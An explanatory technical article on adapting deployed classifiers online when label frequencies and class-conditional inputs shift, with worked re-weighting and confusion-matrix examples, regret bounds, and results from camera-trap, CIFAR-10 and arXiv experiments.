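# Adapting deployed predictive models online when label frequencies and the input-label relation both change

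## Two kinds of shift and how a deployed model can respond

A classifier assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. Developers train it on labelled examples, and its accuracy usually falls when the inputs it receives after deployment differ statistically from those examples. This difference is called distribution shift. Online adaptation means adjusting the deployed model as inputs arrive, normally without their correct labels.

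Both kinds of shift can occur with camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion. Ecologists train a species classifier on photographs from existing cameras and then run it on photographs from a new one. Hyenas that were rare at the original sites may be common at the new site, and every species appears against different vegetation, in different light and at a different angle. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier on photographs from more than 200 cameras for *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with natural shifts. Its macro F1 score, which gives rare and common species equal weight, was 47.0 out of 100 on held-out photographs from those cameras and 31.0 on photographs from other cameras.

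Newer models do much better at some sites and still fail at others. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (Jeon, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested BioCLIP 2, a general model for biological images, on 546 camera traps without training it on the individual sites. It was more than 90% accurate at 161 of them and between 50% and 80% accurate at another 162. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (Fergus, 2026) compared models on 31,131 images from places in Kenya, Namibia and Malawi that had supplied no training data for the regional models. A model built for sub-Saharan animals named the right species in 90.1% of images, while SpeciesNet, a global classifier, did so in 53.0%. SpeciesNet returns a coarser label, such as a genus, when it is uncertain. It named a species in only 57% of the images, so its shortfall came mostly from missing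 species names rather than wrong ones.

### Which part of the distribution changes

Write x for the input and y for its class. The joint probability p(x,y) is the chance of meeting photograph x together with species y, and it splits into two factors in either of two ways:

p(x,y) = p(y) p(x|y) = p(x) p(y|x)

In the first version, p(y) is how often each species turns up, and p(x|y) is the range of pictures a given species produces. In the second, p(x) is how often each kind of picture turns up, and p(y|x) is the probability of each species given the picture, which a classifier tries to output. Both versions are always true. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) recommends the first for predicting a cause from its effect, which fits camera-trap classification because the animal produces the picture.

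Label shift means that the label frequencies p(y) change between training and deployment while p(x|y) stays the same. *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts* (Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a diagnostic tool that moves to a region where a disease is more or less common but has the same symptoms. Covariate shift means that p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays the same. Conditional shift means that p(x|y) changes, so the inputs within a class look different. The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a class "car" that is mostly sedans in training and trucks in deployment. Joint shift is label shift and conditional shift at once, which normally happens with a camera at a new site.

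The vocabulary is not settled, and some papers use "conditional shift" for a change in p(y|x), which Maharana and colleagues call concept shift when p(x) stays fixed. The categories also overlap, because the two factorisations describe the same distribution. Fog alters the pictures of every species, so it is a conditional shift. It is also a covariate shift if each foggy picture is as likely to show a zebra as the same picture would have been in the training data.

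Under pure label shift, p(y|x) changes even though the animals' appearance does not. A grainy night photograph that could show a jackal or a hyena should get a different answer where hyenas are plentiful than where they are rare. This change in p(y|x) follows exactly from the change in p(y), by Bayes' rule, which makes label shift tractable. However, *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes that researchers have criticised the assumptions of label shift alone and covariate shift alone as insufficient for common adaptation tasks.

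### The re-weighting formula

Let "old" mark the training distribution and "new" the deployment one. Bayes' rule at the new location reads

p_new(y|x) = p_new(x|y) p_new(y) / p_new(x)

Under label shift p_new(x|y) equals p_old(x|y), and Bayes' rule at the old location gives p_old(x|y) = p_old(y|x) p_old(x) / p_old(y). Substituting this yields

p_new(y|x) = [p_new(y) / p_old(y)] × p_old(y|x) × [p_old(x) / p_new(x)]

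The last bracket is the same for every class, so it disappears once the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. What remains is the re-weighting formula:

p_new(y|x) ∝ [p_new(y) / p_old(y)] × p_old(y|x)

Re-weighting a prediction means multiplying each class probability by the ratio of that class's new frequency to its old one, then normalising. *Online Adaptation to Label Distribution Shift* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) derives this formula and builds its online method on it.

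Suppose the training photographs were 60% jackals, 30% hares and 10% hyenas, and the new site has 20% jackals, 30% hares and 50% hyenas. For one dim photograph, the model outputs 0.6 for jackal, 0.1 for hare and 0.3 for hyena.

| Species | Model's output | New / old frequency | Product | After normalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jackal | 0.6 | 0.2 / 0.6 = 1/3 | 0.2 | 0.11 |
| Hare | 0.1 | 0.3 / 0.3 = 1 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
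| Hyena | 0.3 | 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 | 1.5 | 0.83 |

The prediction changes from jackal to hyena. Dividing each output by the old frequency gives 0.6/0.6 = 1 for the jackal and 0.3/0.1 = 3 for the hyena, so a picture of a hyena is three times as likely to look like this one as a picture of a jackal is. Hyenas were rare enough in the training data to outweigh that evidence, but they are not that rare at the new site.

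The result is only as good as what goes into it. The model's outputs have to be close to the true probabilities at the old locations, and someone has to know the new frequencies or estimate them, which is possible from the model's own predictions. A class that was absent from training has an old frequency of zero, and no ratio exists for it. Above all, p(x|y) must not have moved. If it has, the substitution in the derivation fails and another factor survives:

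p_new(y|x) ∝ [p_new(y) / p_old(y)] × [p_new(x|y) / p_old(x|y)] × p_old(y|x)

The middle bracket depends on both the photograph and the species, so even exact species frequencies are not enough to determine it.

### Predicting without ever receiving a label

Wu and colleagues set out the online protocol that much of this work follows. At each step, an input and its label come from the current distribution, but the model receives only the input. After making a prediction, it receives neither the correct label nor the size of its error. The adaptation method then produces the model for the next step from the original classifier and all the unlabelled inputs so far. Their example is a model that tells flu from hay fever. The two share symptoms all year, but which is more common depends on the season, and doctors need an answer for each patient on arrival, before a batch of new cases has accumulated.

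In practice, many methods take inputs in small batches, and some update before predicting. Access to labels is a larger difference. In StreamTrap, the benchmark that Jeon and colleagues built from their 546 cameras, the labels for each period become available before the model is used on the next, so its adaptation results concern an easier problem than adapting without labels.

The usual measure of success is regret, the model's average loss minus that of a comparator. Wu and colleagues use static regret, which compares the model with the single fixed model that, in hindsight, would have done best over the whole period. *Online Label Shift* (2023) uses dynamic regret, which compares it with the best model at each step. The choice matters when conditions swing back and forth. Suppose the best single flu classifier errs on 20% of patients over a year, the best classifiers for each season together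 err on 10%, and the adapting model errs on 15%. The adapting model's static regret is then minus 5 percentage points, and its dynamic regret is plus 5.

No method can match the step-by-step comparator if the class frequencies jump randomly, so guarantees on dynamic regret depend on how much the frequencies change. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) measures this by summing the absolute changes in all the class frequencies between consecutive steps. A stream that changed once, from the old jackal, hare and hyena frequencies above to the new ones, would have a total of 0.4 + 0 + 0.4 = 0.8, regardless of its length. A deployed model cannot compute its own regret because it has no labels, so researchers use regret in proofs and in experiments where they withhold the labels from the model.

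### Re-weighting the outputs or updating the network

One family of responses leaves the trained network unchanged and re-weights its outputs using a running estimate of the label frequencies. For example, *Label Shift Aware Adaptation for Online Zero-shot Learning with Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training* (2026) adapts the predictions of CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with written class names, without changing any of CLIP's parameters. Such methods take little computation because they estimate only one number per class, but they apply the same correction to every input. In the example above, the correction raises the odds of hyena against jackal fifteenfold, from 1:2 to 7.5:1, and the same factor applies to every photograph at the site. If the new camera's background makes jackals look like hyenas in only some pictures, no set of class weights can treat those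 pictures differently from the rest. The CLIP paper addresses only label shift and describes handling it together with covariate shift as challenging.

The other family changes the network itself, using the unlabelled inputs. This is test-time adaptation, and three kinds of update recur in it.

Batch-statistic updates rely on batch normalisation, which many image networks use. For each internal channel of the network, it subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation. Ordinarily both numbers are fixed once training ends. Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, changed one line of code to recompute them from each batch of deployment inputs. If every picture at a new site is darker, subtracting the new mean offsets the darkening. Accuracy improved markedly on artificially corrupted images, but much less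 convincingly on more natural shifts. A change in label frequencies can also distort the normalised values. Suppose a channel's value is 1 for zebras and 0 for everything else. In a batch with 20% zebras, its mean is 0.2 and its standard deviation is 0.4, so a zebra comes out at (1 − 0.2)/0.4 = 2. With 80% zebras, the mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is still 0.4, so the same zebra comes out at 0.5. Maharana and colleagues report this sort of bias in video streams, where one kind of object dominates many frames in a row.

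Entropy minimisation adjusts the network so that its predictions become more confident. The entropy of a prediction is

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

summed over the classes c. It is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when the classes are level. With natural logarithms, the prediction (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) has entropy 0.90 and the prediction (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) has 0.39. The standard early method is Tent, by Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*. It recomputes the batch statistics as above and then follows the gradient of the entropy to tune the scale and offset that come after each normalisation, less than 1% of the network's parameters. By default the prediction for a batch comes before this tuning, which therefore affects only the next batch. For a single image there is a useless way to reach zero entropy, namely to give everything to the class already in front. Wang and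 colleagues guard against this by optimising whole batches over shared parameters. On ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted photographs, Tent cut the error to 44.0%, from 49.9% with new batch statistics alone. When they moved a model from handwritten digits to photographed house numbers, a much harder change, Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%. The method presupposes that confident predictions are mostly right. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, list the consequences when they are not: the update reinforces confident mistakes, and under severe shift or a shift in the label frequencies the predictions can collapse.

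Self-supervision gives the network a substitute task whose labels can be computed from the input itself. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, rotated each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and had the network predict the angle. The network has shared early layers followed by two branches, one for the angle and one for the real classes, and is trained on both tasks. In deployment, the method adjusts the shared layers to reduce the angle error on each incoming image before predicting its class. The online version carries the adjusted layers over to the next image. Unlike Tent, the method needs a network trained with the extra branch from the start. It also needs a substitute task that is relevant to the real one. On video frames, the online version raised accuracy on dogs to 22.4%, from 14.7% for a plain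 network. On airplanes, it did not improve on the 70.2% achieved by training with both branches alone. Sun and colleagues attributed the difference to rotation being a less meaningful task for airplanes.

Re-weighting assumes that only p(y) has changed. The methods that update the network come mostly from work on covariate shift. Maharana and colleagues describe covariate shift as the most common setting in the literature they survey, although studies of covariate and label shift together are increasing.

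### Settings, and the data for choosing them

All of these methods have hyper-parameters, settings that the developer fixes beforehand. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the model, and the window length sets how many recent inputs go into an estimate. Developers normally try several values and keep the one that scores best on validation data, which are labelled examples not used in training. The natural validation data for a model about to enter a new location would come from that location, but *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (2024) points out that no such labels exist in test-time adaptation.

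One substitute is in-distribution validation data, which are held-out labelled examples from the training locations. The other is out-of-distribution validation data, which are labelled examples from locations used for neither training nor the final test. Koh and colleagues chose the latter for their camera-trap benchmark, with separate sets of cameras for training, choosing hyper-parameters and testing. They reasoned that the change from the training cameras to the validation cameras resembles the change to the test cameras. Held-out pictures from the training cameras involve no such change, so a method that leaves the model unchanged already does well on them, and a learning rate large enough to be useful at a new site may look harmful.

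Published gains depend on how the researchers chose the hyper-parameters. Jeon and colleagues tested ways of repairing a camera-trap model after an update, including blending its parameters with those of the original model. These methods recovered much of the lost accuracy, but the team had picked the hyper-parameters that maximised performance, so they present the gains as an optimistic upper bound. They describe choosing hyper-parameters without access to future data as an open challenge.

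## Adapting online when only label frequencies change

Re-weighting requires the class frequencies at the new location, which developers cannot count directly without labels. They can count how often the model predicts each class, but some of those predictions are wrong. If they have measured on labelled data how often the model confuses each class with each other class, they can use those error rates to estimate the true frequencies from the predictions.

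This idea predates the online problem. In *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002) already called it the standard procedure and proposed an alternative based on expectation-maximisation (EM), a general statistical algorithm. Their method re-weights every prediction using the current estimate of the frequencies, averages the re-weighted predictions to get the next estimate, and repeats until the estimate settles. In one test, two classes were equally common in training, but the first made up only 10% of the new data. EM estimated its share at 14.7%, and the confusion-matrix method estimated 18.1%. Adjusting the predictions with these rough estimates still raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6% with EM and 93.1% with the confusion matrix, compared with 94.0% using the true frequencies.

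*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) revived the confusion-matrix method for modern classifiers and proved error bounds for it. The paper's example is a pneumonia model whose training data contained 0.1% pneumonia cases. In January it predicts pneumonia for 5% of patients, and the true rate is probably higher, because a model trained when the disease was rare tends to predict "no pneumonia" in ambiguous cases. Like re-weighting, the method requires that p(x|y) stays fixed and that no classes are missing from the training data. It also requires an invertible confusion matrix. The model can be biased or inaccurate, as long as its errors are measurable and differ between classes.

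Both methods work on a batch of new inputs collected in advance. Wu and colleagues showed how to use the confusion matrix on one input at a time, and later work on joint shift starts from their method.

### The estimator, step by step

The confusion matrix C has a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class, so C[i,j] is the probability that the model predicts class j when the true class is i. Suppose that a classifier for flu and hay fever has the following confusion matrix on held-out labelled patients:

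| True class | Predicts flu | Predicts hay fever |
|---|---|---|
| Flu | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Hay fever | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Let q be the vector of current label frequencies and a the vector of current prediction frequencies. The derivation has four steps.

1. The share of inputs that the model assigns to class j is the sum, over the true classes i, of q[i] × C_now[i,j]. In matrix form, a = C_nowᵀ q, where ᵀ marks the transpose. This holds under any kind of shift.
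2. Replace C_now, which nobody can measure without new labels, with the matrix C from the held-out data. **This step uses the assumption that p(x|y) is fixed.** The prediction depends only on x, so if flu patients look the same as before, the model confuses them with hay fever patients as often as before.
3. Invert the matrix: q = (Cᵀ)⁻¹ a.
4. Replace a with a single prediction. If the model predicts class j, let e_j be the vector with a 1 in position j and 0 elsewhere. The average of e_j over many inputs is a, so the average of q̂ = (Cᵀ)⁻¹ e_j is q.

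The result q̂ is therefore an unbiased estimate of the label frequencies from one unlabelled input. In the example,

(Cᵀ)⁻¹ = [1.4, −0.6; −0.4, 1.6]

so a prediction of flu gives the estimate (1.4, −0.4) and a prediction of hay fever gives (−0.6, 1.6). Neither is a possible set of frequencies, since no disease can account for 140% of patients. They are right only on average. If 90% of patients have flu, the model predicts flu for 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 75% of them, and the average estimate for flu is

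0.75 × 1.4 + 0.25 × (−0.6) = 0.9

The standard deviation of a single estimate is 0.87 here. If the label frequencies stay constant throughout, averaging 100 estimates reduces it to 0.087, and averaging 10,000 reduces it to 0.0087. The noise is worse when the model can barely separate two classes, because the entries of the inverse matrix become large. Under conditional shift, step 2 fails and introduces a bias that averaging does not remove.

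### Estimating the loss and its gradient

The same method estimates the error rate of any classifier f, including one that has never been deployed. Its current error rate is the sum over classes of q[i] × (1 − C_f[i,i]), where C_f[i,i] is the share of class i that f classifies correctly. Wu and colleagues measure these shares on the held-out data, which again assumes a fixed p(x|y), and substitute q̂ for q. The formula is linear in q, so the estimate is still unbiased.

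The original flu classifier errs on 20% of flu patients and 30% of hay fever patients. Suppose a re-weighted version, which favours flu, errs on 5% and 60%. When 90% of patients have flu, the true error rates are 21% and 10.5%. If the original classifier predicts flu for a patient, the estimated error rates are 1.4 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.16 for the original and 1.4 × 0.05 − 0.4 × 0.6 = −0.17 for the re-weighted version. If it predicts hay fever, they are 0.36 and 0.93. It predicts flu for 75% of patients and hay fever for 25%, and averaging the estimates with these weights gives exactly the true error rates, so unlabelled patients are enough to show which version is better this season.

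Wu and colleagues search only among re-weighted versions of the original classifier, each defined by a vector p that replaces the new label frequencies in the re-weighting formula. This restriction is the third part of the method that relies on p(x|y) being fixed, because re-weighting is the full correction only under that assumption. They find the gradient of the loss by calculating how a small change in p would alter each class's held-out error rate, then combining these changes with q̂ as weights.

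A very small change in p usually flips no prediction in a finite held-out set, so the computed gradient of the error rate is zero. Wu and colleagues tried two remedies. One compares the error rates at values of p that are further apart and smooths the result. The other replaces the error rate with a surrogate loss, one minus the probability that the model gives to the true class, which changes smoothly with p.

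### Gradient descent, Follow The History and windows

Online gradient descent moves p a small distance downhill after each input:

p_next = Proj(p − η × estimated gradient)

Here η is the learning rate, and Proj returns the nearest vector whose entries are non-negative and add up to one. Wu and colleagues set η = √(2/T)/L for a stream of T inputs, where L is the greatest possible length of the estimated gradient. They prove that the expected average error then exceeds that of the best fixed re-weighting by at most L√(2/T), a bound that halves when T quadruples.

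The proof requires the loss to be convex in p, meaning that the loss at the midpoint between two vectors is never above the average of their losses. Wu and colleagues tested this on random vectors but did not prove it. It held in 99.5% of 10,000 cases, and the violations in the rest were small.

Follow The History is simpler. It sets p to the average of all the estimates q̂ so far. The reasoning starts from a classical strategy that picks, at each step, whichever p would have had the lowest average loss up to then. Because the loss is linear in q, this is the best p for the average of the past estimates. If the original classifier outputs exact probabilities, the best p for any frequencies q is q itself, so the search is unnecessary. With M classes, and with probability at least 1 − 2M/T⁷, the average regret is at most

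2L ln(T)/T + 4Lc √(M ln(T)/T)

where L now bounds how fast the loss can change with p, and c grows with the entries of the inverse confusion matrix. If the classifier's probabilities are not exact, the bound gains a term proportional to the average distance between q and the best p. That term does not shrink as the stream gets longer, so calibration matters here. Wu and colleagues calibrated their classifiers by temperature scaling, which adjusts the confidence of all predictions with a single number. After it, more than half of the distances they sampled were below 0.005, and without it they were much larger.

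The fixed-window variant averages only the last w estimates, so unlike Follow The History, it can discard estimates from old conditions. However, it has no regret bound, and someone has to choose w. The two bounds also assume that the confusion matrix is known exactly, although in practice it is estimated from a finite held-out set.

### Simulated shifts on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes. Wu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on three fifths of the usual training images and used the rest to calibrate it and estimate its confusion matrix. They drew streams of 100,000 test images from two mixtures, one with 55% dogs and 5% of every other class, and the other with 55% cats. Images of each class always came from the same pool, so p(x|y) stayed fixed.

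When the stream kept to the dog mixture throughout, the unadapted classifier erred on 12.43% of images, the best fixed re-weighting on 7.78% and Follow The History on 7.68%. The last two are equal within the variation between runs. The other streams moved gradually from dogs to cats or switched back and forth at regular intervals. These are the error rates in percent, with gradient descent in its surrogate-loss version:

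| Method | Gradual | Switch every 100 | Switch every 1,000 | Switch every 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 11.63 | 11.63 | 11.62 | 11.63 |
| Best fixed re-weighting | 10.24 | 10.25 | 10.24 | 10.24 |
| Follow The History | 10.36 | 10.27 | 10.25 | 10.33 |
| Window of 100 | 10.19 | 12.15 | 8.85 | 8.46 |
| Window of 1,000 | 9.52 | 10.25 | 11.16 | 7.84 |
| Window of 10,000 | 9.53 | 10.26 | 10.26 | 10.83 |
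| Gradient descent | 9.75 | 10.24 | 10.21 | 10.05 |

Follow The History matches the best fixed re-weighting everywhere but never clearly beats it. In the switching streams, its estimate settles at the long-run average of 30% dogs and 30% cats, which is wrong at every step.

Windows do badly when they are as long as the time between switches, and much better when they are short compared with it. Right after a switch, a window as long as the period contains only images from the old mixture, and these remain the majority until halfway to the next switch. This lag is the same fraction of the period in all three matching cases, but the error falls from 12.15% to 11.16% to 10.83% as the window grows. The difference must come from noise in the estimates. A window of 100 suffers from both lag and noise, and it is the only one in the table that does worse than no adaptation.

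Gradient descent was never clearly worse than the best fixed re-weighting and was sometimes better, and its learning rate came from the formula above, without tuning. Wu and colleagues therefore recommended it for practical use. The best window beat gradient descent by more than two percentage points when switches were 10,000 steps apart, but choosing that window requires knowing the interval between switches in advance.

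### Classifying arXiv papers from 1991 to 2020

To test a natural shift, Wu and colleagues predicted which of 23 categories each of 233,748 computer science papers from the preprint server arXiv belonged to. They sorted the papers by date, trained a linear classifier on the oldest half, calibrated it and measured its confusion matrix on the next quarter, and used the newest quarter as the stream. The classifier's input was a list of tf-idf weights for the words in each abstract, which are high for words that are frequent in that abstract but rare in others.

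| Method | Error (%) |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 27.21 |
| Best fixed re-weighting | 25.56 |
| Follow The History | 25.62 |
| Window of 100 | 30.14 |
| Window of 1,000 | 26.09 |
| Window of 10,000 | 25.87 |
| Gradient descent, finite differences | 25.52 |
| Gradient descent, surrogate loss | 25.70 |

The best adaptation lowered the error rate by 1.69 percentage points, removing about 6% of the classifier's mistakes, compared with about 12% or more in each of the simulations above. A window of 100 papers has only about four per category, so its poor result is unsurprising. All the other methods came within about half a percentage point of the best fixed re-weighting, which suggests that frequencies moved slowly or that tracking them more closely gained little.

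Wu and colleagues present this as a natural label shift. Category frequencies certainly changed as fields grew, but p(x|y) probably did not stay fixed. If it had, computational linguistics abstracts from 2020 would use the same words, equally often, as those from the 1990s. But BERT, a language model that many later abstracts mention, appeared only in 2018. The classifier's penalty on large weights gives zero weight to any word absent from the training abstracts, so such a word cannot help to identify a paper's category. The meaning of the labels may have changed too. A paper's true label is the first category listed for it, so if neural-network researchers began listing "machine learning" first instead of "neural and evolutionary computing", the contents of both categories changed.

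The design reduces this problem somewhat because the confusion matrix comes from papers written after the training set and just before the stream, so it already reflects part of the change in vocabulary. A random split would have measured the classifier's mistakes on older papers and probably given a less suitable matrix. The assumption can also be tested, because every arXiv paper has a label. Under pure label shift, the classifier's confusion matrix should be the same on early and late test papers, apart from sampling noise. The overall error rates in the table show that re-weighting helped on this stream, but the remaining 25.5% error could be due to ordinary difficulty or conditional shift.

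### Following frequencies that keep moving

A guarantee relative to the best fixed re-weighting is weak when every fixed re-weighting performs poorly on the stream. Bai, Zhang and colleagues, in *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees*, therefore aimed for low dynamic regret. They also argued that the convexity assumption "can hardly be satisfied", because the classifier finally picks the highest-scoring class, which makes the error jump as p changes.

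Their alternative is to update the classifier's own parameters instead of a re-weighting vector. They keep the labelled training data, compute the average loss for each class, and sum these averages, weighted by the estimated current class frequencies. Under the label shift assumption, the old examples of a class still represent the new ones. A single estimate of the total loss may not be convex, because some weights are negative. In the example above, the estimate after a prediction of flu is 1.4 times the flu loss minus 0.4 times the hay fever loss. But the estimate's expected value is convex whenever the loss is convex in the parameters, as in logistic regression, and this is enough for the proof.

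The bound depends on V, the total drift in the class frequencies over the stream. For gradient descent with learning rate η, the total dynamic regret over T steps is at most of the order of

ηT + 1/η + √(VT/η)

The model adapts too slowly to follow the drift if η is too small and follows the noise if η is too large. When the drift is not negligible, the best compromise is η proportional to (V/T)^(1/3), which gives a total regret of order V^(1/3) T^(2/3), or (V/T)^(1/3) per step. Each switch between the dog and cat mixtures adds 1 to V, since the shares of dogs and cats both change by 0.5. Over 100,000 steps, switching every 100 steps gives V = 999 and switching every 10,000 gives V = 9, so the regret bound is nearly five times higher for the faster stream.

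V is unknown, and without labels the usual ways of tuning η during the run do not work. Bai and colleagues therefore run several copies of gradient descent in parallel, each with twice the learning rate of the one before, and average their parameters, giving more weight to copies with a lower estimated loss so far. This algorithm, ATLAS, achieves the same order of regret as the best learning rate and needs nine copies for 10,000 steps. A refined version, ATLAS-ADA, also uses a guess about the next label frequencies, for example that they repeat periodically. On a synthetic stream whose label frequencies switched at regular intervals, with 100 inputs per step, the error was 7.87% without adaptation, 6.50% with Follow The History, 4.27% with ATLAS and 3.39% with ATLAS-ADA using the periodic guess. On a slowly changing stream, Follow The History did better than ATLAS, with an error of 4.70%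 against 5.44%.

Baby, Garg and colleagues, in *Online Label Shift*, returned to re-weighting and removed the need for convexity altogether. Deep networks and decision trees do not have convex losses, and gradient descent cannot update a decision tree at all. Baby and colleagues separate the problem into two parts. One part tracks the label frequencies and the other re-weights the original classifier with the result. If the loss changes by at most G times the change in the frequency vector, then

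total dynamic regret ≤ G × Σ ‖q̂_t − q_t‖

where q̂_t is now the tracked estimate at step t and q_t the true frequencies. What remains is a well-studied problem called online regression, which means following a moving quantity from noisy measurements. The measurements are the single-input estimates, computed here from the classifier's probabilities rather than its top choice. Used directly they would be too noisy, since their errors add up in proportion to T. The algorithm that the team used, FLH-FTL, combines running averages over different stretches of the past. In effect it averages over a long stretch while the frequencies are stable and a short one when they change, without anyone choosing a window.

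Such algorithms keep the sum of squared tracking errors to the order of T^(1/3) V^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the errors is then at most √(T × T^(1/3) V^(2/3)) = T^(2/3) V^(1/3). ATLAS has the same rate, and Baby and colleagues proved that no algorithm can improve on it in the worst case by more than logarithmic factors. They measure regret against the original classifier re-weighted with the true frequencies. If that classifier's probabilities are poor, an algorithm can have low regret and still have high error.

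Both teams tested on CIFAR-10 with the same type of fast-changing simulated stream and ten images per step, and their results disagree:

| Method | Error in Bai and colleagues (%) | Error in Baby and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 20.82 | 16 |
| Follow The History | 17.06 | 11 |
| Gradient descent on the re-weighting | 17.66 | 16 |
| Gradient descent on the parameters | 15.93 | 14 |
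| ATLAS | 14.98 | 13 |
| FLH-FTL | – | 10 |
| Re-weighting with the true frequencies | – | 5.4 |

ATLAS clearly beat Follow The History in the first set of experiments and lost to it in the second. The amount of held-out labelled data is a more likely reason than the length of the streams, which also differed (10,000 steps against 1,000). Baby and colleagues used less held-out data than the earlier papers because developers usually want to train on as much labelled data as they can. Methods that retrain parameters need the held-out examples at every step. As the held-out set grew, the other methods improved, while FLH-FTL stayed about the same.

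The gradient descent that Wu and colleagues recommended did worse than Follow The History in both columns and gave no improvement in the second. Gradient descent did better in later tests by Bai and colleagues on arXiv papers, with an error of 24.82% against 27.69% for Follow The History, so its ranking depends on the data. Those tests simulated the changes in frequency, so they do not help with the question of vocabulary. Better tracking could still reduce the error, as the last two rows show. If the true frequencies were known at every step, re-weighting alone would cut the error from 10% to 5.4%.

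### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Later work has mostly changed how the frequencies are estimated. Hu and Barria (2025), in *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors*, adapt the EM approach of Saerens and colleagues to streams. Their method updates the estimate after each input and combines it with a prior distribution over the possible frequencies, which it also updates. One parameter sets the step size, with smaller steps giving more accurate estimates but slower reactions to change. They tested the method on the 100-class CIFAR-100 dataset, with the rarest training class one fifth as common as the most common one. On the most unbalanced of their long-tailed test sets, the online method reached 68.11% accuracy, against 68.32% for its batch version, which uses all the inputs at once, and 68.31% for the batch confusion-matrix method. The test frequencies differed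 from those in training but were constant, so this comparison does not measure how well the method follows drift.

The same experiments show that the confusion-matrix estimate can be unstable when some training classes are rare. When the rarest training class was one fiftieth as common as the most common, re-weighting with this estimate gave 45.06% accuracy in one test, compared with 52.93% for EM. In another test with almost the same class frequencies, the accuracies were 51.99% and 52.73%. This instability is expected because some rows of the matrix are estimated from very few examples.

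*Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (Alsulaimawi, 2026) covers two-class problems. The ratio p(x|y=1)/p(x|y=0) does not depend on the label frequencies, so a model can estimate it once and then adjust only the threshold above which it predicts class 1. The method estimates the current frequencies by treating the model's confident predictions as labels. Alsulaimawi proves a total regret of order √(T log T) against a comparator that uses the true frequencies. For a given positive amount of drift, this grows more slowly with T than the general limit of T^(2/3) V^(1/3). This slower growth is possible because the proof assumes that the frequencies change smoothly and that few inputs lie close to the decision boundary.

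Other work goes beyond re-weighting. *Online Feature Updates Improve Online (Generalized) Label Shift Adaptation* (2024) extends all three teams' algorithms to update the network's features as well. *Adapting to Online Distribution Shifts in Deep Learning* (2025) handles general shifts by merging the predictions of learners started at different times, but leaves learning from limited feedback to future work. Streaming remains an open problem even for pure label shift. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) introduces a batch estimator and calls the streaming case a crucial next step. It also reports that current methods for adjusting a classifier to the estimated label frequencies give unreliable results.

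*Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) describes a way to check a correction when some labels arrive. The developer fixes the class weights in advance. For each labelled input, the test divides the re-weighted model's probability for the true label by the original model's, and it multiplies these ratios together as labels come in. In the camera-trap example from the previous section, the correction raised the probability of hyena from 0.3 to 0.83 and lowered that of jackal from 0.6 to 0.11. If the animal is a hyena, the product grows by a factor of 2.8, and if it is a jackal, the product shrinks to less than a fifth. If the original model's probabilities were correct, the product would have at most a 5% chance of ever exceeding 20, however often someone checked it. This guarantee fails if the developer uses the same labels to choose the weights and to run the test.

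## Camera traps and other new locations where both change

Most methods in the previous section assume that only the label frequencies change. Public datasets of wildlife photographs, satellite images and hospital records show that a new location usually brings conditional shift as well.

### Species classification at new cameras

iWildCam, the camera-trap dataset in the WILDS benchmark, contains 203,029 photographs from 323 cameras in several countries. Each photograph has one of 182 labels, including "empty". Koh and colleagues assigned whole cameras at random to training, validation or test, and also held back some days from the training cameras. They then trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, without any adaptation:

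| Set | Cameras | Photographs | Macro F1 | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 243 | 129,809 | – | – |
| In-distribution validation | Training cameras, other days | 7,314 | 48.8 | 82.5 |
| In-distribution test | Training cameras, other days | 8,154 | 47.0 | 75.7 |
| Out-of-distribution validation | 32 others | 14,961 | 37.4 | 62.7 |
| Out-of-distribution test | 48 others | 42,791 | 31.0 | 71.6 |

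Species frequencies differ between cameras because each camera watches one spot and the same animals keep returning to it. The most common animals in the dataset include the ocellated turkey (8% of photographs), which lives in Central America, and the impala (4%), which lives in Africa, so no camera photographs both. The share of empty pictures also varies. The network had higher accuracy but lower macro F1 on the test cameras than on the validation cameras, and Koh and colleagues attribute part of this to the smaller share of empty pictures at the validation cameras.

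Pictures of each species also change with light, angle and background. Koh and colleagues suspect that the network overfits to particular species appearing in particular places. If its training pictures show a species at only three waterholes, the network may partly have learned to recognise the waterholes.

Accuracy, which depends mostly on empty pictures and common species, was 4 points lower on the unseen cameras than on the known ones, and macro F1 was 16 points lower. Some of the macro F1 drop may not be due to the shift, because macro F1 averages over only the species present in each set, and the sets do not contain exactly the same species. Koh and colleagues did not train a model on the test cameras to check whether those cameras are harder, but argued that random assignment should make the two groups about equally difficult.

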